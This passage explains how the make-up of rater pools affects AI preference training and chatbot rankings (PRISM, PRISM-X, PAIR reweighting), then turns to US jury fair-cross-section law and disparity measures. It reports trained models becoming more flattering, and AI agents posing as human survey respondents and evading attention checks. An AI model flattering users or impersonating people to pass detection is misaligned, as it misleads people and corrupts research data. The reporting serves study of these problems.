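The most serious differences are probably in how people come to fill a place in the sample. *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight*, a meditation study that recruited on Prolific, reports that most responses there come from members who happen to be online when a task appears. Members also choose tasks by topic, pay and length, so a long task about AI may attract people who already like the technology. Only a year after ChatGPT's release, 77.5 per cent of PRISM's participants had used a language model directly. A sample can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still have far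 too many such people.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for education, income or politics. They also point out that discarding people to improve the match on known traits makes the sample smaller, and so more likely to be unbalanced on unknown ones.

### Different people ask different questions

In the first of three case studies, the researchers tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted what they talked about. Software grouped opening prompts with similar meanings into 22 topics, which covered 70 per cent of the prompts. They then estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each topic, after allowing for the type of conversation.

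About 11 per cent of these effects were significant at the 1 per cent level, roughly eleven times as many as expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. People born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

A difference between two groups' ratings may therefore reflect what they asked about. Suppose everyone gives a model 80 points for its answers about recipes and 50 for its answers about abortion. If 40 per cent of Americans' conversations and 10 per cent of Europeans' are about abortion, and the rest are about recipes, the model will average 68 points among Americans and 77 among Europeans. The two groups agree about every answer, but a developer who saw only the averages might conclude that they wanted different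 models.

An analyst can remove this effect by calculating each group's average for each topic and then combining the topics in the same proportions for both groups. But dividing 1,500 people among 22 topics leaves few ratings from a small group on any one topic. People may also ask different questions within a topic, such as what the law says about abortion or whether abortion is wrong. DICES raters were shown the same conversations, which avoided the problem but provided no evidence of what they would have asked.

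A company training a reward model should remove the effect, because it needs to know how people judge the same answer. But if the company wants to know whom its product serves badly, it should keep the effect, because the Americans in the example do receive worse answers to the questions they ask.

Differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement in PRISM. The researchers found clusters of nearly identical prompts from varied people, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even within these clusters, individuals differed in which answers they preferred.

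### How rankings changed with the raters

The second case study ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of the three conversation types from each participant. The ranking is based on an imaginary visitor who keeps moving between models and, for any two models, tends to move towards the one that wins more of the direct comparisons between them. A model's score is the share of time the visitor spends with it.

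The rankings depended on both the subject and the raters. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those from Africa.

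The regional results are less reliable than they appear. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores varied so much that no model clearly stood out among the top ten. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could explain much of the shift in those regions' rankings. The groups may also have discussed different topics, even with equal numbers of each conversation type.

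### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

The third case study bears most directly on how to choose a rater pool. The researchers let a small sample of people choose one model and then measured how well that choice suited others. For a sample S and an affected group G,

chosen model = the model with the highest average rating in S

welfare of G = the average rating that members of G gave the chosen model

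The researchers' second measure of welfare was how often members of G rated the chosen model highest among the opening answers they saw. They repeated the exercise with many random samples, separately for the two countries. Some samples contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched group, and others contained 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The affected groups were the whole population, people who were not men, people who were not White and people under 45.

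Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. Suppose, for example, that model A's true average rating is 4 points higher than model B's, and that the difference between one person's ratings of the two has a standard deviation of 30 points. A sample of ten people would wrongly prefer B about 34 per cent of the time, while a sample of 100 would do so about 9 per cent of the time.

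Samples from a single group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. In the American data, the models chosen by samples of 100 men served the whole population worse than those chosen by mixed samples of the same size. For any target level of welfare, the mixed samples were at least as likely to reach it.

Samples of 100 White Americans appeared to choose models that, compared with those chosen by mixed samples, gave the whole population higher average welfare but left non-White people worse off. White people are the majority, so a small gain for them can outweigh a larger loss for others in the average. A company that judged its rater pool only by average user satisfaction could therefore conclude that excluding minorities had improved its model.

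No model suited most people. By the second measure, the best model for Americans came first only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick among four answers. Better sampling could help a company find the least unpopular model, but a majority would still often prefer another.

"Welfare" here means only that people liked an answer when they read it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have favoured an offensive model because it was more entertaining, and that preferences can conflict with a person's own interests. Averaging the ratings also treats 80 points as meaning the same for everyone, although some people use more of the slider than others. The second measure avoids this problem but does not capture how strongly people feel.

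The test may also exaggerate how well each sample's choice served its own group. The researchers drew the samples from the same few hundred people whose welfare they measured, so some people both helped choose the model and counted among those it affected. Testing the choices on new participants would have been fairer. The samples also chose among finished models, whereas a developer uses ratings to train a new one, so the effects may differ in size when ratings are used for training.

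### PRISM-X: the raters return

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original participants in 2025 to judge the models. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained one copy on everyone's pooled preferences. Another copy also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it used to adapt its answers. A third model had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. Participants talked to these three and the original model without knowing which was which.

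| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Average rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences, with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled preferences only | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training produced most of the benefit, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The researchers had thought training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but it did not. They suggest that the participants share many preferences.

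The experiment does not show that the pool's diversity helped, because no model was trained on data from an equally large but narrower pool. The judges had also supplied some of the training data. OpenAI's test of InstructGPT was stronger in this respect because it included held-out raters, who had supplied none. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the experiment.

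A diverse pool can also share a bias. The trained models wrote longer answers, and adjusting for length sharply reduced the pooled model's advantage. An AI grader rated the trained models as more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants tended to reward both traits.

The team also tested whether AI could replace the participants by having GPT-4o play each of them from their PRISM profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants. But it picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Gemma had also been a poor substitute for DIVE's raters.

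Developers can now also use Community Alignment, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a multilingual dataset with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries.

### Raters who may not be people

Quotas on an online platform work only if the volunteers are real people who describe themselves truthfully. PRISM's researchers asked participants not to use AI to write their responses but did not install software to prevent it. The researchers inspected 100 of the texts by hand and judged that people had written all of them. Even if they could recognise AI writing perfectly, finding none in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

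The risk has grown since then. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys while posing as a person with an assigned age, race, education and income. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. The study showed that such agents were feasible but did not establish that many were already in use.

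Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They first gave a set of tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people would fail, and kept the five that best separated people from AI.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
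| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed, compared with 5 of 211 people tested in person. Chance could explain the difference. Some failures elsewhere may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk, which had by far the worst result, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

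A study funded by Prolific was more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that it flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, though about 16 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders test its detection tool. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a Prolific employee, argues that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a platform that monitors its members. The low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific is consistent with this, but their tests may have missed some agents.

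They also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all the tests, and it was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have profited from using it. This financial deterrent will weaken as AI becomes cheaper, and it is already weaker for specialist rating work that pays much more per hour.

People who answer with AI's help are a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34 per cent of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Their demographic details may be accurate, but if a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the chatbot's preference is recorded as the rater's. Real people can also lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people in ineligible countries who take surveys anyway, which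 would undermine country quotas like PRISM's.

False identities distort results most in small groups. Ten impostors in a pool of 1,000 are only 1 per cent of it, but if all ten claim to belong to a minority with 20 genuine members, they are a third of the group's apparent members. Weighting that group upwards would increase their influence. If the same AI model produced all ten sets of answers, their similarity could also look like agreement within the group.

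Stricter identity checks would keep out some impostors but could make the pool less representative. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, expect undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries to be among those most likely to refuse biometric checks. PRISM already had too few people from outside the West. A developer that adds such checks should record how many people from each group leave at that stage, since filling quotas with people who accept the checks would hide the loss.

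## Reweighting annotations to match a population: the PAIR method

To match the census, PRISM dropped participants whom survey researchers would usually have kept and weighted. Machine-learning researchers typically make no correction, according to the course by Eckman and colleagues.

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which applies survey methods to training data, gives an example of the risk. A keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing than others to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in an unclear photograph. A model trained on such labels would find too many violations. A developer could recruit people with more varied motives, train the raters to judge more alike, or weight their labels. Training raters can remove genuine differences of opinion, whereas weighting keeps those differences and corrects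 their proportions.

### Copying labels to rebalance a dataset

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, turned the idea of weighting into a procedure called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It changes only the training data, so a developer can apply it after the raters have finished:

1. Sort the raters into strata, such as graduates and non-graduates, whose shares of the target population are known.
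2. Give each label its stratum's post-stratification weight, as in a survey.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, K, to bring them close to whole numbers.
4. Round each weight and put that many copies of the label into the training data.

In the paper's example, two thirds of the raters are type A and one third are type B, but the population is split evenly between them. Each A label gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, and each B label gets 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. Multiplying these weights by K = 4/3 gives 1 and 2. Each A label therefore appears once and each B label twice, so a tweet with six A labels and three B labels ends up with six of each.

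Without the scaling step, rounding can cancel the correction. If the pool were 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, the weights would be 0.83 and 1.25, and both would round to 1. With K = 2.4 they become 2 and 3, which balances the groups exactly but makes the dataset 2.4 times as large. A developer could avoid the extra rows by multiplying each label's contribution to the training error by its weight. Eckman and colleagues mention this option but test only copying.

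### A simulation with two types of rater

To test the method against known opinions, the team simulated a population. It started with 3,000 tweets that Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Annotation Sensitivity*. Fifteen people had judged whether each tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The team drew 12 of the 15 judgments at random and treated the share of "yes" answers, p, as the population's view of the tweet.

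The team then invented two equally common types of people. Type A people call a tweet offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, both kept between 0 and 1. The team varied β from 5 to 30 percentage points, and for each value drew new labels and built four training sets. The last column below gives the expected average label when p is 50 per cent and β is 30 points.

| Training set | A labels per tweet | B labels per tweet | Average share of "offensive" labels |
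|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results. Their main measure was calibration error, the average distance between the probability the model gave for "offensive" and the share of people who chose that label.

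For offensive language, models trained on the unbalanced sets were worse calibrated, and the error grew with β. Models trained on the adjusted set did about as well as those trained on the representative set at every level of β.

The results for hate speech were unstable, and the adjustment did not clearly improve them. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the label's rarity (raters applied it only 16.7 per cent of the time) and the design of the simulation. Suppose 5 per cent of people see hate speech in a tweet and β is 20 points. Type A's probability can fall only to zero, while type B's rises to 25 per cent, so the representative set averages 12.5 per cent. The unbalanced sets average 8.3 and 6.3 per cent, which is closer to the original 5 per cent. This may explain why the representative set had the worst calibration of the four for β between 10 and 20 points.

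The team therefore repeated the test on tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of people had flagged (267 for offensive language and 360 for hate speech), where neither limit applies. The adjustment again restored calibration for offensive language and showed signs of helping with hate speech too. A rater's background probably also matters most on disputed tweets.

These results come from a single random draw of labels for each value of β. The five seeds varied the training but not the labels, so the spread across seeds leaves out the uncertainty from drawing the labels.

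### Why accuracy scores can miss the problem

The researchers also calculated F1, a common accuracy score that combines the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flagged. For offensive language, F1 barely differed between the four training sets. A developer who checked only F1 would have concluded that the make-up of the pool did not matter.

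F1 depends on yes-or-no decisions, while an unbalanced pool mostly changes the underlying probabilities. With β at 15 points, the nine-label set lowers the average label by about 5 points. A model that learned this shift perfectly would give a tweet a 75 per cent chance of being offensive instead of 80, and the decision would still be "yes". Only tweets with a true share between 50 and 55 per cent would change from "yes" to "no". But if a company sends every post above 30 per cent to a human moderator, posts with a true share between 30 and 35 per cent would not be reviewed.

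Probabilities matter even more when developers train chatbots on preference data. In the earlier example of 100 raters, weighting for education lowered support for answer A from 61 to 55 per cent. A still wins, so a test that checks only which answer won would show no change. But at the ideal end point of RLHF with τ at 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give A about 88 times as often as B without the weights, and about 7 times as often with them. Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR only on yes-or-no classifiers, so it is an open question whether it works as well for reward models.

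### A copied label is not a new opinion

Copying labels corrects the proportions but adds no information. In the adjusted set, each tweet has 12 labels from nine judgments. By Kish's formula, its effective sample size is 12² ÷ (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8, slightly less than the nine labels the developer collected. Any mistake by a type B rater also counts twice.

In the simulation, these errors largely averaged out because the team drew every label independently, as if from a new person. In a real pool, a few type B raters might supply all the B labels for thousands of tweets. Copying those labels would double the influence of both the raters' personal quirks and the tendencies they share with other type B people.

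Items usually get three labels each. If a third of the raters are type B and the developer assigns work at random, about 30 per cent of items will have no B label to copy. After copying, items that more B raters happened to judge will also have more rows, and so more influence on training.

A developer should calculate each group's share of the pool by counting labels, not people. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that platforms often put no limit on how much one person can label. A few prolific raters can therefore dominate a dataset. Suppose 20 of 100 raters lack degrees but produce half the labels. If the target share for people without degrees is also half, their labels need no adjustment. Weights based on headcount would raise their share to 80 per cent.

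### How much do demographics explain?

In the simulation, rater type accounted for every systematic difference between raters. In practice, developers have to define strata by traits they can record and compare with population figures, usually demographics. Weighting on these traits reduces bias only if they are related to how people rate.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets of subjective judgments, including toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' recorded traits, mainly demographics and sometimes attitudes, explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in labels. Similar information explained 72 per cent of the variance in how Americans said they had voted for president in 2012. Such traits are therefore much more informative to a pollster weighting respondents than to a developer weighting raters.

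*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict ratings from age, gender, race and education. The researchers combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, and trained a version of Llama 3 to predict how each person would rate a text. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, adding their demographics improved predictions somewhat, and adding an identity number for each person improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

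The earlier improvement came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so their demographic profile was enough to identify them. The model had learned how particular raters behaved and very little about how their demographic groups did.

PAIR relies on the raters in a stratum to represent people outside the pool. For the weighting to work, the average rating in each stratum must be about right, but individual ratings need not be predictable. Groups can have different averages even when their members vary widely.

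Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined this difference between individuals and averages. In three datasets, including DICES, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the disagreement about the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. They also trained models to predict ratings, with and without information about the raters. Having a model reason about each rater's demographics made its predictions for individuals slightly worse, but it cut the squared error in predicting the whole pool's average from 0.120 to 0.075. Individual differences outweigh group differences in a single rating, but they largely cancel out when many ratings are averaged. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how people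 in general would react, not from differences between groups.

A small share of explained variance can correspond to a sizeable gap. If two equal groups judge an item that splits people evenly, the share of variance that group membership explains is the square of the gap between them:

- A gap of 10 percentage points explains 1 per cent.
- A gap of 25 points explains about 6 per cent, close to the highest figure that Wang and colleagues found.
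- A gap of 60 points, the largest in the PAIR simulation, explains 36 per cent.

Four of the six values of β in the simulation therefore assumed a larger difference than any single trait produced in these datasets, though several traits together could explain more. The benefit of weighting also depends on how unbalanced the pool is:

error in the average = (share in the pool − share in the population) × gap between groups

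If two thirds of a pool belongs to group A, a gap of 25 points gives an error of about 4 points. The layout of the rating screen can matter as much. According to the course by Eckman and colleagues, the share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent across five screen designs in the experiment that produced the PAIR tweets.

Groups of raters can also differ much more on particular texts than they do on average. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language while allowing for each rater's personal strictness. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait had a clear overall effect, but in one of them, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters'. PAIR can handle such patterns because it copies under-represented raters' ratings of each text. But the patterns varied so much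 between datasets that a developer could not safely use one project's results to choose strata for another.

### Weighting on attitudes

If demographics are weak predictors, a developer could weight on raters' opinions about the subject instead. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that people's views on whether toxic content is a problem greatly help predict what they label as hate speech. Pew's finding that party affiliation improved the weighting of opt-in polls also supports this approach.

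In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), 43 British crowdworkers labelled social media posts and answered questionnaires from social psychology. People with high scores for authoritarianism were more likely than those with moderate scores to call a post sexist. People who strongly favoured social hierarchy, or who thought feminist demands were unfair to men, were less likely to do so. These effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while the effect of gender did not.

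This is weak evidence that attitudes matter more than gender, because it comes from only 43 people. The estimated effects of gender (1.16, standard error 0.54) and hostility to feminism (−1.54, standard error 0.60) were similar in strength but fell on different sides of the significance threshold. People with very high authoritarianism scores also showed no significant effect, which is odd if authoritarianism itself drives the labels.

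No census records attitudes, so a developer would have to ask its raters and a good sample of the target population the same questions, and hope that the raters answered honestly even though their work might depend on their answers.

The developer would also have to decide whether it wanted the effect of reweighting. If people hostile to feminism were underrepresented in the pool, weighting them up to their share of the public would probably make a sexism detector more lenient. That change is correct if the aim is to report what the public considers sexist, but a company that wants to protect the targets of abuse might reasonably refuse to reweight.

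### Raters who recruit one another

Weights based on personal traits can also miss how people entered the pool. Someone with 20 friends who already work as raters is much more likely to hear about the work than someone with two. Raters who join through friends may share opinions that age and education do not capture.

*Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addresses rater pools whose members are connected through social, institutional, geographic or platform networks. Standard training on such a pool can fit a model to the preferences of the best-connected groups instead of those of the intended population. The paper's method uses the connections between raters to reweight their feedback to match a chosen target population. In tests on simulated networks and on preference data for language models, it recovered the target population's preferences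 more accurately than standard methods and reduced differences in performance between language groups. The method requires information about how raters are connected, which raters may not want to share and a developer that hires through vendors may not have.

### Chatbot rankings weighted to a census

Developers can weight the ratings they use to compare finished models, as well as those they use for training. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this at Prolific, the platform that supplied raters for DIVE and PRISM. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

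The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and gave each chatbot a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. They then averaged the adjustments using census shares:

population skill = baseline + (age average + ethnicity average + politics average) ÷ √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The model treats small groups more cautiously than PAIR, which copies their labels in full, errors included. It pulls a small group's adjustment towards zero unless enough data supports it. But the model only adds the adjustments together, so it has no term for a view held mainly by, say, young Black women, and it doesn't include gender.

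Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and each of the 22 demographic groups supplied only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or five to seven for each possible pair of models.

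With census weights, the ranking represents the adults of two countries, including many who never use a chatbot. If people over 55 were 40 per cent of adults but 15 per cent of users, Magistral Medium would score better if the weights were based on users instead of the census. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter did not settle whether the right population is the people who use a model or the people it affects. In a keynote talk after the PAIR experiments, Eckman (2025) still listed the choice of population as an unanswered question.

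## The fair cross-section rule for American juries

Courts can decide whom a pool should represent more easily than AI developers can, because an American jury represents the community around the court. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to an impartial jury from the place where the crime happened. Since 1975 the Supreme Court has held that courts must select these juries from a fair cross-section of the community. Judges still disagree about how closely the pool must match the community, and other constitutional rules limit what officials may do to correct a mismatch.

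### From a list of names to twelve jurors

Courts usually fill a jury in six steps:

1. Officials compile a source list, mostly from voter rolls and sometimes from other records such as driving licences.
2. They draw names at random and send out questionnaires to find out who is eligible. Jurors generally have to be adult citizens who live in the area and understand English.
3. The court summons a random selection of the eligible people. Those who appear form the venire, the group from which the court picks juries.
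4. The judge and the lawyers question members of the venire, and the judge removes anyone who could not decide the case fairly. Lawyers call this removal for cause.
5. Each side strikes a limited number of people without having to give a reason. These are peremptory strikes.
6. The people who remain serve as the jury, which usually has 12 members in a serious criminal trial.

The fair cross-section rule covers the first three steps. A defendant can challenge the make-up of the pool at any stage until the potential jurors enter the courtroom for questioning, according to an overview by New York University's Civil Jury Project. The defendant does not have to belong to the missing group or prove that anyone meant to exclude it. A 1968 federal statute applies the same standard to all federal jury trials, including civil ones.

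Groups can drop out of the jury pool at each step. Voter rolls leave out people who have lost the vote because of a felony conviction. In *Absolute Disparity at the Absolute Limit* (2026), a note in a Georgetown law journal, Nash reports that this applied to about one Black adult in 22 in 2024, more than three times the rate for other Americans. Nash also cites a study which found that, other things being equal, the odds that people answered a summons were about 50 per cent higher in neighbourhoods where three-quarters of homes were owner-occupied than where a quarter were.

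Eligibility rules narrow the pool further. Using the 2000 census, Hannaford-Agor and Waters estimated in *Safe Harbors from Fair-Cross-Section Challenges* (2011) that white people made up 75.1 per cent of the population but 81.4 per cent of those eligible for jury service, after excluding children, non-citizens and people with little English. Courts usually compare a jury pool with the eligible population, so this difference would not count as underrepresentation in a challenge.

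### A right to a fair pool, but not to a mirror

In 1972 Billy Taylor went on trial in Louisiana for aggravated kidnapping. State law kept women off juries unless they had filed a written statement that they wanted to serve. Women were 53 per cent of the people eligible in the district, but only 12 of the 1,800 people drawn for venires over about 11 months. None of the 175 people in the venire for Taylor's trial were women.

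In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Taylor's conviction. It reasoned that a jury uses the community's common sense to guard against an overzealous prosecutor or a biased judge, and cannot do so if the pool leaves out large, distinctive groups. But the court added that defendants "are not entitled to a jury of any particular composition". If a pool is half women, about one in 4,000 randomly drawn juries of 12 will be all male, and the defendant could not object to such a jury under the fair cross-section rule.

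Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) turned the principle into a test. A defendant has to show three things:

- The missing group is "distinctive" in the community.
- Its share of the venires is not fair and reasonable compared with its share of the community.
- The shortfall results from systematic exclusion in the way the court selects jurors.

If the defendant succeeds, the state must show that the selection rule responsible clearly serves a significant public interest. Otherwise the defendant gets a new trial.

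Missouri let any woman decline jury service on request. In Jackson County, women could decline when they received the questionnaire and again when summoned, and officials treated a woman who ignored the summons as having declined. Women made up 54 per cent of the county's adults, 26.7 per cent of the people summoned (2,992 of 11,197) and 14.5 per cent of those who appeared (741 of 5,119). About a quarter of the summoned women came to court, compared with just over half of the summoned men.

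The court could use these figures to locate the exclusion. The county had sent its questionnaire to a random sample of registered voters, and nothing suggested that women were missing at that stage. Women's share fell sharply when people answered the questionnaire, and again after the summons. The gap appeared in every weekly venire for nearly a year, so chance could not explain it. Missouri suggested that other exemptions, such as those for teachers and people over 65, might be responsible, but the court said the state had to prove this. An exemption limited to people caring for children would probably have been lawful.

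### Measuring a shortfall

An average of under 15 per cent women was an obvious failure in a county where women were the majority. The case of Diapolis Smith, a Black man whom an all-white jury in Kent County, Michigan, convicted of murder in 1993, was much harder. Black people made up 7.28 per cent of the county's eligible population and 6 per cent of the pool in the six months before his trial. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), which the Indiana Office of Court Services published in extract. The trial court had considered two measures:

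absolute disparity = share of the community − share of the pool = 7.28 − 6 = 1.28 percentage points

comparative disparity = absolute disparity ÷ share of the community = 1.28 ÷ 7.28 ≈ 18 per cent

The shortfall of Black people was therefore just over 1% of the whole pool, but nearly 20% of the places that a perfect match would have given them.

Both measures can mislead. A group that makes up 90 per cent of a community and 80 per cent of the pool has an absolute disparity of 10 points. So does a group that makes up 10 per cent of the community and is missing from the pool. The comparative measure separates these cases (11 per cent against 100 per cent), but it is also 100 per cent when the missing group makes up one person in a thousand, even though most venires would have had no member of that group anyway.

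Another approach is to calculate what the shortfall does to a defendant's chances. Re, in *Jury Poker* (2011), compares an unrepresentative pool to a stacked deck of cards. If the pool is large, and before any strikes,

chance that a 12-person jury has no member of the group = (1 − group's share of the pool)¹²

In Kent County, a perfectly matched pool would have produced a jury with no Black members about 40 per cent of the time (0.9272¹²), compared with about 48 per cent for the actual pool (0.94¹²).

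| | Women in *Duren* | Black people in *Berghuis* | A 5% group missing from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the community | 54% | 7.28% | 5% |
| Share of the pool | 14.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Absolute disparity | 39.5 points | 1.28 points | 5 points |
| Comparative disparity | 73% | 18% | 100% |
| Chance of a jury with no member, matched pool | 0.01% | 40% | 54% |
| Chance of a jury with no member, actual pool | 15% | 48% | 100% |

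For larger groups, a defendant may worry more about having too few members on the jury than about having none. Disparity of risk, a measure Peter Detre proposed in 1994, accounts for this. It compares the actual pool with a representative one that matches the community. For each number of group members below the expected number, it calculates how much the actual pool raises the chance of a jury with that many or fewer. The disparity of risk is the largest of these increases. If a group makes up 25 per cent of the community and 15 per cent of the pool, a 12-person jury from a representative pool would have three members of the group on average. The chance of having two or fewer rises from 39 per cent with the representative pool to 74 per cent with the actual one, an increase of about 35 points. In Kent County the expected number was 0.87, so the only possible shortfall was a jury with no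 Black members, and the chance of that rose by about 7 points.

Detre suggested that courts treat an increase of 37 points as unfair. Re prefers 50 points, by analogy with the usual rule that a claimant in a civil case must show that harm was more likely than not. A 50-point threshold would rule out claims for any group below about 5.7 per cent of the population, even if no member of it ever reached a venire, because most juries would have had no member of the group anyway. Re accepts this result, but it would let officials exclude a small group completely without breaching this part of the test.

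Courts also use the standard deviation to judge whether a shortfall could be luck. If officials draw n names at random from a community in which a group's share is p, the number of group members will vary with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

In a random draw of 1,000 people from Kent County, the expected number of Black people is about 73, with a standard deviation of 8.2. A draw with 60 would be 1.6 standard deviations low, which could easily be chance. In a draw of 10,000, the expected number is 728, with a standard deviation of 26. A draw with 600 would be almost five standard deviations low, and chance would be a very poor explanation. Both draws have the same disparity of 1.28 points. The test measures how sure a court can be that something other than luck caused the shortfall, not how much the shortfall matters. Re argues that the test belongs in the third part of the *Duren*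 test, on causes, instead of the second.

### The courts' disagreement over thresholds

In *Berghuis* the Supreme Court wrote that "each test is imperfect" and declined to choose one. Lower courts use different tests, but many look only at absolute disparity and seldom find a violation below 10 percentage points. A defendant cannot meet that threshold if the group makes up less than 10 per cent of the community. According to a brief that Nash cites, this threshold makes it impossible in most cases to challenge the under-representation of Black people in 75 per cent of American counties, and of Asian Americans or Latinos in more than 90 per cent.

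The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, once had a similar rule. It had never found a violation at an absolute disparity of 7.7 percentage points or below, and no minority group in Montana was large enough to exceed that. In *United States v. Hernandez-Estrada* (2014), the court stopped relying only on absolute disparity, a practice for which it could find no statistical justification. Trial judges in the region may now use whichever measures suit the evidence, but a defendant must also show that the shortfall makes a real difference to the pool. The court found that some other federal appeals courts still used absolute disparity alone, one used absolute and comparative disparity, and one used those two and the standard deviation.

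Nash argues that every court should consider all three measures, as Iowa's Supreme Court has allowed since 2017. This would take little extra work, since the formulas use the same few numbers, and a judge would at least see when a small group was missing altogether. Nash acknowledges that comparative disparity can exaggerate a shortfall in a small group and proposes using the standard deviation as a check, but the standard deviation can only rule out chance. In Kent County, a judge with all three results would know that the disparity was 1.28 points, that it was 18 per cent of the group's expected share, and perhaps that it was not due to chance, but would still have to decide whether it was unfair. Nash would rather err towards protecting defendants, because losing one's liberty after an unfair trial is worse than the expense of a new one.

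Many courts have too few jurors for any of these measures to work well. Hannaford-Agor and Waters give the example of a court that calls 600 people a year in a community that is 2 per cent Asian. It should see about 12 Asian jurors a year, and more than a third of its monthly pools of 50 would have none by chance. Even if the court's procedures excluded Asian people, a defendant would struggle to prove it from the numbers. Hannaford-Agor and Waters therefore recommend that courts focus on the causes of under-representation, whatever its size.

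### Which causes count as systematic

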